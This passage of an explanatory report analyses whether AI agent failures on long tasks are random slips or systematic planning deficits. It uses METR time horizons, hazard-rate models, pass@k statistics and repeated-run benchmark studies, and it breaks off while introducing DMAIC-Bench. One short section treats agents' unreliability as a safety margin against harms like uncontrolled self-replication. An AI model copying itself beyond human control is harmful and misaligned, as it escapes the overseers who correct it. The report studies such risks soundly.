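# Random slips and systematic planning deficits in AI agent failures

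## Two ways a long task can fail

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal by choosing actions, seeing their results and choosing again. Companies and researchers now give agents work that would take a skilled person hours or days, most of it in software, and the agents often fail. Their failures follow two broad patterns. A random slip is a chance error, such as a mistyped name or a misread number, that the agent would probably not make in the same place if it started again. An agent with a systematic deficit lacks a sound way of planning, an accurate picture of how its environment behaves (a world model), or the ability to recover from trouble, so it fails the task in the same way each time it tries.

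A single failed attempt can look much the same whether it comes from a random slip or a systematic planning deficit. Retrying, checking and voting among several copies can remove random slips, but they do little about an error that every copy makes. The difference also matters for safety, because one reason to think present agents cannot do great damage on their own is that they cannot finish long tasks reliably.

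### One task, step by step

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tests agents on a suite of mostly software tasks. In one task, the agent has to write a short program that converts data files from one format to another, inferring the conversion rules from example files. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) lists this task at 56 minutes for a skilled human.

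A language model by itself only produces text. The software around it, called the scaffold, supplies the tools, the memory and the loop in which the model acts. For example, the agent might start by writing a brief thought and a command to list the files. The scaffold runs the command and returns the list. This cycle of thought, action and observed result is one step. In later steps the agent opens an example, drafts the program, tests it, compares the output with the example and fixes what looks wrong. After perhaps thirty steps it reports that it is finished, and an automatic scorer checks the result. The whole attempt is called a run, and its written record is called the trajectory.

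Kwa and colleagues have good reason to count the model and scaffold together as the agent. ShellBench, a recent benchmark of everyday office and household tasks, tested the same models in several scaffolds. According to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*, Meta's model Muse Wonder Full scored 56% in one scaffold and 38.1% in another. So a failure that recurs on every run may come from the scaffold rather than the model. For example, a scaffold that truncates long files will hide the same line from the model every time.

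Suppose two runs at the conversion task fail. In the first, the agent works out every rule correctly but types "user_id" where the files have "userId", and does not notice. In the second, it looks at one example, concludes that dates always put the day first, and never opens the other examples, one of which contradicts this. If fresh runs get the field name right, the first failure was a random slip. If fresh runs also stop after one example, the second failure comes from how this agent works, and further attempts will also produce wrong programs.

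### Slips and mistakes in people

Psychologists have drawn a similar distinction in human error. Donald Norman, in a 1981 paper on action slips, defined a slip as an action that departs from what the person intended. In a mistake, the person does what they intended, but the intention was wrong. A driver who means to stop at the chemist's but drives straight home has slipped, while one who stops at a chemist's that closed last year has made a mistake. James Reason built on this in *Human Error* (1990), grouping slips with memory lapses as failures of execution and treating mistakes as failures of planning. On his account, people make some mistakes by misapplying a familiar rule, and others when no rule fits and they have to reason from an incomplete understanding of the situation.

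Much of Reason's account also applies to AI agents. The wrong field name looks like a slip, and the date rule looks like a misapplied rule. Reason's incomplete picture is close to what AI researchers call a faulty world model.

Norman and Reason's categories don't match this distinction exactly, because they sort errors by their relation to an intention, whereas retries and voting help only if the error doesn't keep coming back. Human slips can be very regular. A driver who means to stop at the chemist's may drive past it every evening out of habit. Similarly, an agent may write an outdated function name in every run because the old name is so common in its training text. That is a slip in form, but retrying won't fix it. Bad plans can also be random. A language model assigns probabilities to possible next words, and the software usually draws one at random, so an agent may choose a poor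 plan in one run out of ten and a good one in the other nine. This report counts that poor plan as a random slip, though Norman would have called it a mistake.

Another of Reason's distinctions, between variable and constant error, comes closer to the one between random slips and systematic planning deficits. One rifleman's shots scatter around the bull's-eye, while another's land in a tight cluster off to the side. An observer can tell the two apart after several shots, without knowing what the rifleman was thinking. This is useful with agents because an agent's written plan is just more text and may not be what produced the action that followed.

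### Independence of what from what?

People who discuss agent reliability often describe errors as "independent" or "not independent". They may mean across the steps of a run, across repeated runs of one agent, or across different models, and they tend to switch between these meanings as they argue.

Errors within a run are independent if an error at step 10 doesn't change the chance of an error at step 11. They may not be independent, because the agent reads its own earlier output, so a wrong conversion rule at step 5 can make every later result that relies on it wrong. The original mistake at step 5 is a root error, and the later mistakes it causes are cascade errors.

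For repeated runs of one agent, the question is whether one failure at a task makes a second failure more likely than the agent's average failure rate would suggest. Two runs that start clean share no memory, so for a given agent and task they are independent, like two tosses of the same coin. But the agent's chance of failure may vary from task to task, so seeing one failure tells an observer something about its chance of failing that task again.

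Independence between models means that agents built on different models fail on different tasks, or at least in different ways. Using one model to check another's work relies on some degree of this independence.

Knowing whether failures are dependent between the steps of a run doesn't tell us whether they are dependent between runs or between models. An early slip can ruin every later step of its run, which makes the steps strongly dependent, but a fresh run may avoid the slip entirely. The steps may also have no influence on one another, but if the agent can never do one of them, every run fails. A different company's model might do that step easily, or it might fail too if both models learned the same wrong fact from the same public documentation.

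### Two agents with the same score

Dependence between runs is the easiest of these to quantify. Suppose agent A has a 0.5 probability of succeeding on each task, while agent B always succeeds on half of the tasks and never succeeds on the rest. On a benchmark with one try per task, both score about 50%.

Suppose each agent gets five tries at each task, with a perfect verifier (a judge that always recognises a correct result). Agent A fails all five with probability 0.5⁵, about 3%, so its success rate rises to 97%. Agent B stays at 50%. If the agents must instead succeed three times in a row on a task picked at random, Agent A does so with probability 0.5³, or 12.5%, while Agent B still does so 50% of the time, because it always succeeds on the tasks it can do.

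Researchers call the first quantity pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and the second pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. If p is the agent's chance of success on a particular task, pass@k for a benchmark is the average of 1 − (1 − p)^k over the tasks, and pass^k is the average of p^k. Among all agents with a mean success rate of 0.5, A gains the most from retries, B gains nothing, and real agents fall somewhere between.

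METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 performs on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent always succeeds on about a third of them, always fails on about a third, and has mixed results on the rest. If we assume for the arithmetic that its chance of success on each mixed task is 0.5, the three agents compare as follows.

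| Agent | One try | At least one success in five | Three successes in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 0.5 on every task | 50% | 97% | 12.5% |
| B: half always, half never | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-5-like mix of thirds | 50% | 66% | 37.5% |

METR's current procedure calls for six runs per task. Agent A would pass all six or fail all six on only about 3% of tasks, compared with roughly two thirds for GPT-5. So a good part of GPT-5's unreliability at this length recurs from run to run. It is harder to say how much, because six runs cannot separate "always" from "nearly always". An agent with a 90% chance of success on a task will pass all six runs about half the time. Repeated failures also don't reveal their cause, since a gap in planning, a missing fact and a broken test all produce the same result.

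The rate of repeated success is also hard to interpret alone. ShellBench gave each agent three identical runs per task, and UA.News reports that the top scorer, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, passed all three on fewer than half of the tasks. A 42% three-run pass rate could come from an agent with a 75% chance of passing each run of every task, or from one that always succeeds on 42% of tasks and never on the others. Telling these agents apart also requires the single-run average.

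### The time horizon

The best-known measure of how long a task agents can handle is METR's time horizon, the length of task that an agent completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled human. METR pays professionals to attempt most of its tasks and uses the geometric mean of the successful times. It then has the agent attempt the same tasks, fits a curve of success rate against length, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. It also reports the length at which the curve crosses 80%, which was roughly five times shorter in the original study.

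A two-hour horizon refers to the time a task takes a skilled person who is new to the project, more like a freelancer than an established employee. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. METR's typical long task resembles debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the previous repairs. A thousand separate one-hour problems therefore do not make a thousand-hour task. A 50% horizon is an average over tasks, so agents A and B could have the same one.

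In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet at around 50 minutes and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and noted that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

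To estimate an agent's time horizon, the task length at which it fails half the time, METR needs many tasks that the agent fails, but its suite has few that the strongest agents fail. METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January, yet only 31 of those take a human eight hours or more. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the human times for long tasks are more often guessed than measured. She gives the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's horizon as 5.3 to 66 hours. Choices in the analysis also affect long horizons more. When METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake in March, its estimates of recent models' horizons fell by up to 20%, while older models' estimates changed less.

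METR has since published an update with harder tasks, some of them longer and some that call for judgement, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 20, 2026). Citing The Information, Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks of about a human working week and that the horizon now doubles every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand, and by his account the human times in the new suite are mostly estimates, so they are very uncertain. Models did worse on the judgement tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of the designs useful.

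Figures from ordinary work are lower still. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the estimated success rate of agents on the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks rises from 23% in March to 46% in October. The investor and author Ramez Naam, a critic of such forecasts, argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the 80% horizon on real work is about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after his own adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and about nine minutes at Google. He compares these with extrapolations from METR's chart that are 33 and 41 times higher. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, and its researchers had already found that agents do worse on messier tasks, so a gap was likely, though perhaps not one this large. In OpenAI's data, agents also succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but 25% of those that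 involved writing code to serve models, a spread that would not occur if agents had the same chance of success at every task.

### The safety-margin argument

Some of the harms that most worry AI researchers, such as an agent developing a weapon by itself or copying itself beyond human control, would take long chains of work. Some argue that if agents cannot finish long tasks reliably, this provides some safety margin, even where they have the knowledge for each part. Evaluators reason partly in this way. When METR reviewed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in late 2025, it judged the model a low risk for automated AI research and uncontrolled self-replication partly because its 50% horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes. How much protection a given horizon provides depends on the pattern of failure behind it. With an agent like A, the margin is small wherever someone can try again and recognise success,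 but larger where the first failure leads to discovery. An agent like B cannot complete the tasks that defeat it by trying harder, so the margin on those tasks holds until a new model or a better scaffold makes them possible. There is no margin on the other half of the tasks, because the agent succeeds at them on the first attempt.

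## How small independent errors add up over a long task

An agent that seldom makes mistakes can still fail most long tasks. Suppose it gets each step wrong with probability e. Then it gets one step right with probability 1 − e, two in a row with probability (1 − e)², and all n steps of a task with probability

success = (1 − e)^n

With an error rate of one step in a hundred, the agent completes 90% of ten-step tasks, 37% of hundred-step tasks and less than 1% of five-hundred-step tasks. Cutting the error rate to one in a thousand raises the success rate to 90% on hundred-step tasks and 61% on five-hundred-step tasks. The agent succeeds half the time on tasks of about 0.69/e steps, where e is the error rate per step, so halving the error rate doubles the length of task it can manage. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) uses this relation to explain why time horizons might grow exponentially.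 If computing power grows exponentially and the error rate falls as a power of computing power, then the error rate shrinks exponentially and the length of task the agent can manage grows exponentially.

The formula holds only if the task needs every step, errors at different steps are independent, and nobody repairs an error. Each assumption makes a large difference. Take the agent with the 1% error rate and a hundred-step task, where the formula gives 37%:

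- If the agent notices and fixes nine errors in ten, its effective error rate is 0.1% and it succeeds 90% of the time.
- If the agent can reach the goal by either of two fifty-step routes, and can tell when one has failed, it succeeds 84% of the time.
- A hundred-step run contains one error on average. If errors always come in bunches of ten, only one run in ten contains any, so 90% of runs succeed.

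Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, popularized the argument in talks in 2023. He applied it to tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model produces one at a time. If each token has a fixed chance of permanently taking the answer off course, long answers almost always go wrong, and LeCun concluded that only a major redesign could fix this. His algebra is correct, but agents can now finish tasks that take very many tokens. To succeed half the time over 100,000 tokens, an agent would need a fatal error rate below seven in a million per token. It seems more likely that most bad tokens do no lasting harm, for example because the agent runs its code, sees an error message and edits the line.

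### A half-life for agents

The philosopher Toby Ord avoided the question of what counts as a step by measuring tasks in human working time, as METR does. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that each agent has a constant hazard rate. The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next unit of task length, given no failure so far. If it is λ per hour, the agent completes a task of t hours with probability

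success = exp(−λt)

This is the compounding formula with a very large number of very small steps. Radioactive atoms decay in the same way, so an agent would have a half-life, equal to its 50% time horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a one-hour half-life would complete half of one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks. An agent that can do a day's work therefore cannot be relied on to do two days' work, even if the second day is no harder than the first.

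Ord drew exponential curves over METR's results for six agents. He judged that they fit about as well as METR's curves, better for some agents and worse for others, even though his have one adjustable parameter per agent and METR's have two. He did not run a formal comparison.

Ord's model predicts that an agent's 80% horizon should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.32, of its 50% horizon. METR had estimated these horizons at 15 and 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. Under the same model, the 99% horizon would be only about a seventieth of the 50% horizon. If horizons double every seven months, the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon did.

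Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks in sequence, where failing any one fails the whole task, and that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. People seemed to do better. In METR's data, they succeeded on about half of the tasks at the 1.5-hour mark and still on more than 20% at 12 hours, where a constant hazard would give about 6%. This may be because people repair more of their mistakes. But METR's human curve also pools people of different ability, and Ord pointed out that this alone would make the curve fall more slowly.

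### A hazard that falls with task length

In January 2026 Gus Hamilton (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Peto's paradox and the future of AI agents*. The paradox in the title is that whales have about a thousand times as many cells as people but do not get a thousand times as much cancer, probably because they evolved better ways of suppressing errors. Hamilton wanted to know whether AI agents have anything similar. He replaced Ord's exponential with the Weibull survival function, which medical statisticians and engineers use when the risk of failure changes over time:

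success = exp(−(λt)^k)

λ sets how quickly failures come, and k sets how the hazard changes over time. If k is 1, the hazard is constant and the formula reduces to Ord's. If k is above 1, the hazard rises, as it does for a car part that wears out. If k is below 1, the hazard falls, so an agent that has got through the first hour is less likely to fail in the next one. With k at 0.6, the hazard after ten hours is about 40% of the hazard after one hour.

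Hamilton found k below 1 for every AI model. It was about 0.6 to 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for human professionals. More capable models had a lower λ, but k showed no clear relation to model size. In his interpretation, a person who understands a task well enough to survive the first few minutes rarely fails later, while AI agents have a higher background rate of random failure throughout. He warned that he was estimating two correlated numbers from limited data, and that length and difficulty are almost the same thing in METR's tasks.

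Ord changed his mind within two weeks because every model's k was significantly below 1. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he noted that the better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since a formula with an extra adjustable number always fits at least as well. He now expects agents to do better than his original model predicted on tasks longer than their 50% horizon, and worse on shorter ones.

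The Weibull curve fits about as well as the one METR already used, a logistic curve against the logarithm of task length. On a standard criterion that penalises curves for extra parameters, Hamilton found the Weibull ahead for seven language models and the logistic ahead for another seven. In its March 2026 note on modelling assumptions, METR compared the curves by leaving out one family of related tasks at a time and predicting the agent's results on it. The Weibull again did about as well as METR's usual curve. The best predictor was a logistic curve with one slope shared by all agents, which suggests that much of the apparent difference in slope between agents is noise. Differences in k between agents probably deserve similar caution.

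The curves nearly coincide where agents succeed between 20% and 80% of the time, but they separate at the extremes. Ord reports that the Weibull gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as the logistic does. For an agent with a one-hour 50% horizon, his constant-hazard model gives a 99% horizon of 52 seconds, while his Weibull model with k at 0.6 gives about three seconds. METR does not publish 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the answer.

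### The 80% horizon as a test

Ord's prediction about the two horizons extends to Hamilton's Weibull model, in which the 80% horizon is 0.32^(1/k) times the 50% horizon.

| k | 80% horizon as a share of the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| 1 (constant hazard) | 0.32 |
| 0.9 | 0.28 |
| 0.6 | 0.15 |
| 0.37 (Hamilton's human value) | 0.05 |

METR originally estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 27 minutes for 80% success and 4 hours 49 minutes for 50% success, a ratio of 0.09. Its original estimates for Claude Mythos Preview were 3 hours 6 minutes and at least 16 hours, a ratio of at most 0.19. Both ratios are well below 0.32 and correspond to a k of about 0.5 for Opus 4.5 and at most 0.7 for Mythos Preview. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, refitted METR's data on its newer task suite, and the slopes for ten leading models imply ratios between 0.10 and 0.25, also below 0.32.

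This is weaker evidence against a constant hazard than it looks, because METR takes both horizons from a single fitted logistic curve. The ratio between them therefore depends only on the curve's slope, and several things can make that slope too shallow.

A few failures on very easy tasks flatten the whole logistic curve, because it predicts almost certain success on a task that takes a person a minute. METR tested this by counting every task shorter than 15 minutes as a success for Claude Opus 4.6. The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon rose from about 0.10 to above 0.2.

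Errors in the human times have a similar effect. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of its researchers' guesses within a factor of four. When it tried to correct for this noise, the ratio for Opus 4.6 rose to about 0.17, though it calls the size of the correction very uncertain. The modelling mistake that METR fixed in March, a penalty on steep slopes, had also flattened every curve. It raised the 50% horizons of strong models and lowered 80% horizons generally.

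Such choices can change the result substantially. For Opus 4.5, Zhao's slopes imply a ratio of 0.25 on METR's older task suite and 0.18 on the newer one, compared with 0.09 from METR's original estimates. This raises the implied k from about 0.5 to as high as 0.8. The model's 50% horizon is also uncertain. In a January note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) could not say whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5 hours. Ord had expected Opus 4.5 to have a human-like k because its two horizons were so far apart, and was puzzled when Hamilton's estimate was similar to those for other AI models. The penalty on steep slopes may explain part of the gap between the two horizons.

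The corrections all bring the ratio closer to 0.32, and GPT-5 reaches 0.29 in Zhao's fit to the older suite. So success across METR's tasks probably falls off more slowly than it would under a single constant hazard, but the values of k for individual agents are rough.

### How a mixture of tasks imitates recovery

If some tasks are harder than others, the hazard will fall even for an agent that never recovers from a mistake. A falling hazard is therefore not enough to show that agents notice their mistakes and recover, or that they improve as a task goes on.

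Suppose half the tasks in a suite have a constant hazard of 0.1 per hour and the other half a constant hazard of 1 per hour. At each task length, an evaluator sees only the average of the two.

| Task length | Success on easier tasks | Success on harder tasks | Average success | Apparent hazard per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90% | 37% | 64% | 0.36 |
| 4 hours | 67% | 2% | 34% | 0.12 |
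| 8 hours | 45% | under 1% | 22% | 0.10 |

If every task had the same constant hazard, the one-hour success rate (63.6% before rounding) would imply a four-hour rate of about 16% (0.636^4 ≈ 0.16), but the actual average is 34%. The apparent hazard falls by two thirds between one hour and four, even though each task's hazard is constant, because hard tasks account for most of the failures at short lengths and easy tasks account for nearly all the successes at four hours.

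The mixture would also look like a falling hazard on the 80% test. Its 80% horizon is about 26 minutes and its 50% horizon is about 1 hour 48 minutes, a ratio of roughly 0.25. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the same ratio in METR's original study. A Weibull curve would need a shape parameter k of about 0.8 to match that ratio, and a k below 1 means the hazard falls over time.

Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper, before Hamilton's analysis. Zhao has since shown that any logistic horizon curve with a ratio of 0.25 or less could come from tasks whose hazards are each constant but differ from task to task. It could also come from tasks whose hazards rise as they go on, if difficulty varies enough. In one simulation, Zhao gave every task a constant hazard and varied the rates, and a Weibull fit to the pooled results gave a k of 0.53, lower than for most of Hamilton's leading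 models. Zhao's paper is a single-author preprint, and Zhao reports that AI assistants did much of the mathematics. However, the results used here follow in a few steps from long-established theorems in survival statistics, and readers can check the worked example above with a calculator.

Mixing can only make the pooled hazard fall, so a shallow horizon curve is not evidence that hazards fall within tasks, though an unusually steep one would be evidence that they rise.

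METR's tasks vary a great deal in difficulty at a given length. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted a statistical model that gives each task its own difficulty. A sizeable share of the tasks were as hard for AI models as typical tasks some 22 times longer. Allowing for this spread cut the estimated 80% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet from METR's 15 minutes to under a minute. That drop is probably too large. A statistician who works with METR built a similar model and got 80% horizons for recent agents about twice as long as METR's. He or she suggested that Moss had counted errors in the estimates of how long tasks take humans as real differences in difficulty. Even so, it seems very unlikely that METR's tasks have nothing like this much variation.

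Difficulty also does not grow evenly with task length. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how hard each of METR's 228 tasks is for AI models and compared this with how long the task takes humans. Difficulty barely increased between 2 and 30 minutes, then climbed steadily. Their curves predicted held-out results better than METR's straight-line assumption did. An agent's success rate will therefore hardly drop between 2 and 30 minutes, and a survival analysis will show a low hazard there. This may only be because METR's half-hour tasks happen to be about as hard for AI models as its five-minute ones.

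Using METR's data to estimate how likely an agent is to fail at each point "as the task goes on" requires assuming that a four-hour task is like a one-hour task that continues for three more hours. METR records each task's length and whether the run succeeded, but does not compare an agent's first hour on a task with its fourth. Nobody can check the assumption against METR's results, because its suite contains no task at two lengths. An experimenter could test it by cutting the same long task off at several points and running the agent repeatedly on each version.

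### Random slips and permanent gaps on the same curve

The horizon curve is still useful for its original purpose, estimating the chance that an agent will complete an unfamiliar task of a given length from a similar suite. Its estimates are reasonable in the middle of its range, whether METR fits a logistic or a Weibull. The shape of the curve does not show whether the agent would fail the same task again.

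Random slips and systematic deficits can both produce a perfectly exponential decline in success as tasks get longer. Consider two agents and a suite of tasks, each made of 69 steps drawn at random from a huge catalogue. One agent has a 1% chance of slipping at any step. The other never slips, but it can never do 1% of the steps in the catalogue. The first agent completes a task with probability 0.99^69, or about 50%. The second also completes about half of the tasks, because about half contain none of the steps it can't do. Their success rates would match at any other task length too, so both agents have the same horizon curve, the same half-life and the same ratio between their 80% and 50% horizons.

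Ord's account of tasks as chains of subtasks fits both agents equally well. Retries would tell the two apart, as they did with agents A and B, because only the agent that slips at random would benefit from retrying.

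## What repeated attempts at the same task show

If each of those two agents attempts every task ten times, the one that slips at random will succeed about five times on most tasks, while the other will succeed every time on some tasks and never on the rest. Real agents usually show a mixture of these patterns, with many tasks at both extremes and many in between. Researchers have several ways of measuring this mixture.

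### Estimating pass@k and pass^k

The formulas given earlier for pass@k and pass^k need the agent's true chance of success on each task, which nobody knows. An evaluator sees only that the agent succeeded on c of N runs. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, set out the standard estimators for one task, which are correct on average:

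pass@k = 1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(N, k)

C(N, k) is the number of ways to pick k runs out of N. The first formula counts the selections that contain only failures and subtracts their share from 1. The second counts the selections that contain only successes.

Suppose an agent succeeds on three runs out of five. Of the ten possible pairs of runs, one contains two failures and three contain two successes, so pass@2 is 0.9 and pass^2 is 0.3. An evaluator who put the observed success rate of 0.6 into the original formulas would get 0.84 and 0.36 instead. This method overestimates pass^2 on average, because squaring a noisy estimate magnifies errors above the true value more than errors below it.

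For a whole benchmark, the evaluator computes an estimate for each task and then averages the estimates. Applying the formulas to the benchmark's average success rate instead would assume that every agent, like agent A, has the same chance of success on every task. The estimators also only work for k up to N, so estimating pass@10 from three runs per task requires an assumption about how the agent's chances vary from task to task.

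### How much of the variation lies between tasks

Pass@k and pass^k depend on k, but a single number can describe how far an agent's failures pile up on particular tasks. Let p be the agent's mean success rate and p_i its chance of success on task i. The result of one run on a randomly chosen task has variance p(1 − p). Part of that variance comes from differences between tasks and the rest from luck within each task:

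p(1 − p) = Var(p_i) + average of p_i(1 − p_i)

The share of the variance between tasks is therefore Var(p_i) / (p(1 − p)). It is 0 for agent A and 1 for agent B. It also equals the correlation between the results of two runs at the same task, so it measures how well one result predicts the next. For the GPT-5-like mix of thirds described earlier, the share is two thirds.

Chance inflates estimates of this share when each task has only a few runs. With three runs per task, agent A would by luck pass some tasks three times and others not at all. An evaluator who treated these observed pass rates as the true p_i would calculate a between-task share of about one third for agent A, when the true value is 0. One remedy is to estimate Var(p_i) as pass^2 − p², using the estimator above for pass^2.

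A high share, even when estimated correctly, doesn't mean that any task is impossible for the agent. An agent with a 90% chance on half of its tasks and a 10% chance on the other half has a share of 0.64, close to that of the mix of thirds. Yet with five tries at each task, it would complete 41% of the harder half.

### Why extra tries bring smaller and smaller gains

If an agent has probability p of solving a task on each independent try, the probability that k tries all fail is (1 − p)^k, which shrinks exponentially as k grows. An agent with a 10% chance of success per try fails all of its first ten tries about 35% of the time, and all of its first hundred less than 0.01% of the time.

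The decline can be far slower over a whole benchmark. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown, Juravsky and colleagues had models attempt mathematics and programming problems up to 10,000 times each. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, one model solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt and 56% with 250. In many of their tests, the logarithm of pass@k approached zero as a power of k, so once a model has solved most of the problems, each tenfold increase in attempts cuts the unsolved share by roughly the same factor.

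*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains how the failure rate on each problem can fall exponentially with repeated tries while the average across problems follows a power law. The model solves the easy problems within a few tries, so the ones left unsolved are increasingly hard on average. For example, suppose an agent's chance p of solving a task in one try is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across tasks. The average chance of failing all k tries, (1 − p)^k, is then 1/(k + 1), which leaves 10% of the tasks unsolved after nine tries and 1% after 99. The same sorting of easy from hard can make a hazard appear to fall with task length.

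The share of tasks left unsolved falls more slowly when more of the tasks have a success chance close to zero. If p is the chance of success on one try and the density of tasks near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1), the share unsolved after k tries eventually falls as k^(−b). When b is 0.3, ten times as many tries only halve that share.

These curves don't show whether the remaining tasks are impossible or just very hard. An agent that succeeds once in a thousand tries on average needs about 690 tries for an even chance of at least one success. That many tries may be practical on a short mathematics problem, but if each run takes hours, the task is effectively impossible for the agent.

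### Fifteen models with five runs per task

Most studies of agents use far fewer runs. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks, with each agent attempting every task five times. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. In τ-bench, the agent handles customer-service requests, such as changing a flight booking.

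Outcome consistency is the average over tasks of (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the observed success rate on a task. A task the agent always passes or always fails scores 1, and a task it passes half the time scores 0. Outcome consistency was low for all 15 models, including the newest, and did not reliably improve on both benchmarks. An agent scores low only if it has mixed results on many tasks, so a good part of these agents' failures did not recur on every run.

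A high consistency score would be harder to interpret. An agent with a 95% chance of success on every task would score 0.81 given enough runs, even though all its failures would be random and its between-task share would be 0. Smaller models often matched or beat larger ones on consistency. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways of solving a task and so vary more. Another reason may be that weak models fail many tasks every time, which also counts as consistency.

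The experiments used a temperature of zero for models that allow it. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each word, and at zero the model should always pick the most probable one. Results still varied from run to run. The paper attributes this to small rounding differences and to changes in how servers group requests. The agents tended to choose similar kinds of action each time but in a different order.

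### Tasks solved always, sometimes and never

In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) sorted tasks by whether an agent solved them on every run, on some runs or on none. They ran an agent built on GPT-5 ten times on each task in OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks. The agent solved about 78% of the tasks at least once (pass@10) and about 36% on every run (pass^10), so it never solved about 22% and had mixed results on about 42%.

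Random slips at a uniform rate could not produce this pattern. An agent with the same chance of success on every task would need to succeed on 90% of runs to pass 36% of tasks ten times in a row, and it would then almost never fail a task all ten times. The 42% of tasks with mixed results are just as hard to reconcile with fixed abilities, so this agent has many failures of both kinds.

They also ran agents built on three strong models three times on each task. The fourth column below shows the result expected if each agent had the same chance of success on every task. The last column gives the range of between-task shares consistent with the one-run and three-run success rates.

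| Model | Success on one run | Three successes in a row | Three in a row with equal chances | Between-task share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 58% | 45% | 19% | 0.59–0.74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 61% | 35% | 0.65–0.78 |
| Kimi 2.5 | 51% | 36% | 13% | 0.51–0.67 |

For these agents, differences between tasks account for at least half of the variation, and perhaps as much as three quarters. Sampling error widens the ranges somewhat.

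Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues then changed one condition at a time to find out why agents were unreliable. Removing the randomness from word choice made two of three smaller models more reliable and the third less reliable. None came close to repeating its successes every time. Cosmetic changes to the computer's environment lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate of three successes in a row from 61% to 56%.

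Clearer instructions made a larger difference. The researchers rewrote each task description to specify what the automatic checker would test, without giving away the solution. The rate at which GPT-5 succeeded three times in a row rose from 45% to 58%, Claude's from 61% to 67% and Kimi's from 36% to 38%. Some of the original failures therefore occurred because the instructions didn't match what the checker tested. An agent can fail every attempt at such a task if it consistently interprets an ambiguous instruction in a reasonable way that the checker doesn't accept.

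In another experiment, agents received a plan drawn from earlier runs at the same task, including what had worked and what had gone wrong. After two rounds, GPT-5's success rate rose further, from 58% to 65%. This suggests that some of its intermittent failures came from bad plans that it chose only in some runs. Kimi also improved, but Claude did slightly worse, so the effect may depend heavily on the quality of the extracted plan.

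### Training that makes successes more regular

If the two patterns of failure are distinct, some improvements should affect one and have little effect on the other. Milletarì and Kundu give an example from Thinkingbox, a benchmark of 507 business tasks in areas such as retail and banking support. They compared the model Qwen-3.8-27B before and after reinforcement fine-tuning, which is training that rewards successful attempts.

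After training, the model's average success rate rose in all five business areas, for example from 48% to 62% in banking support. But pass@20 barely changed, so given twenty tries the original model could solve about as many tasks as the trained one. Estimates of pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, rose. The training seems to have made the model succeed more regularly on tasks it could already do, while adding few new ones. Neither version succeeded on any attempt at 35 of the 507 tasks.

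This result comes from one model and one training method, and different training might well have extended the range of tasks the model could solve. But an agent can score higher on average and still have all of its systematic deficits.

### A failure that most agents repeat

In *DMAIC-Bench*, Peng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found a kind of failure that recurs much more consistently. They ran each of 13 agents three times on each of 97 simulated industrial quality-control projects. DMAIC stands for define, measure, analyse, improve and control, the stages of a standard method for improving a manufacturing process. Early checks in each project determine which later analyses are valid.

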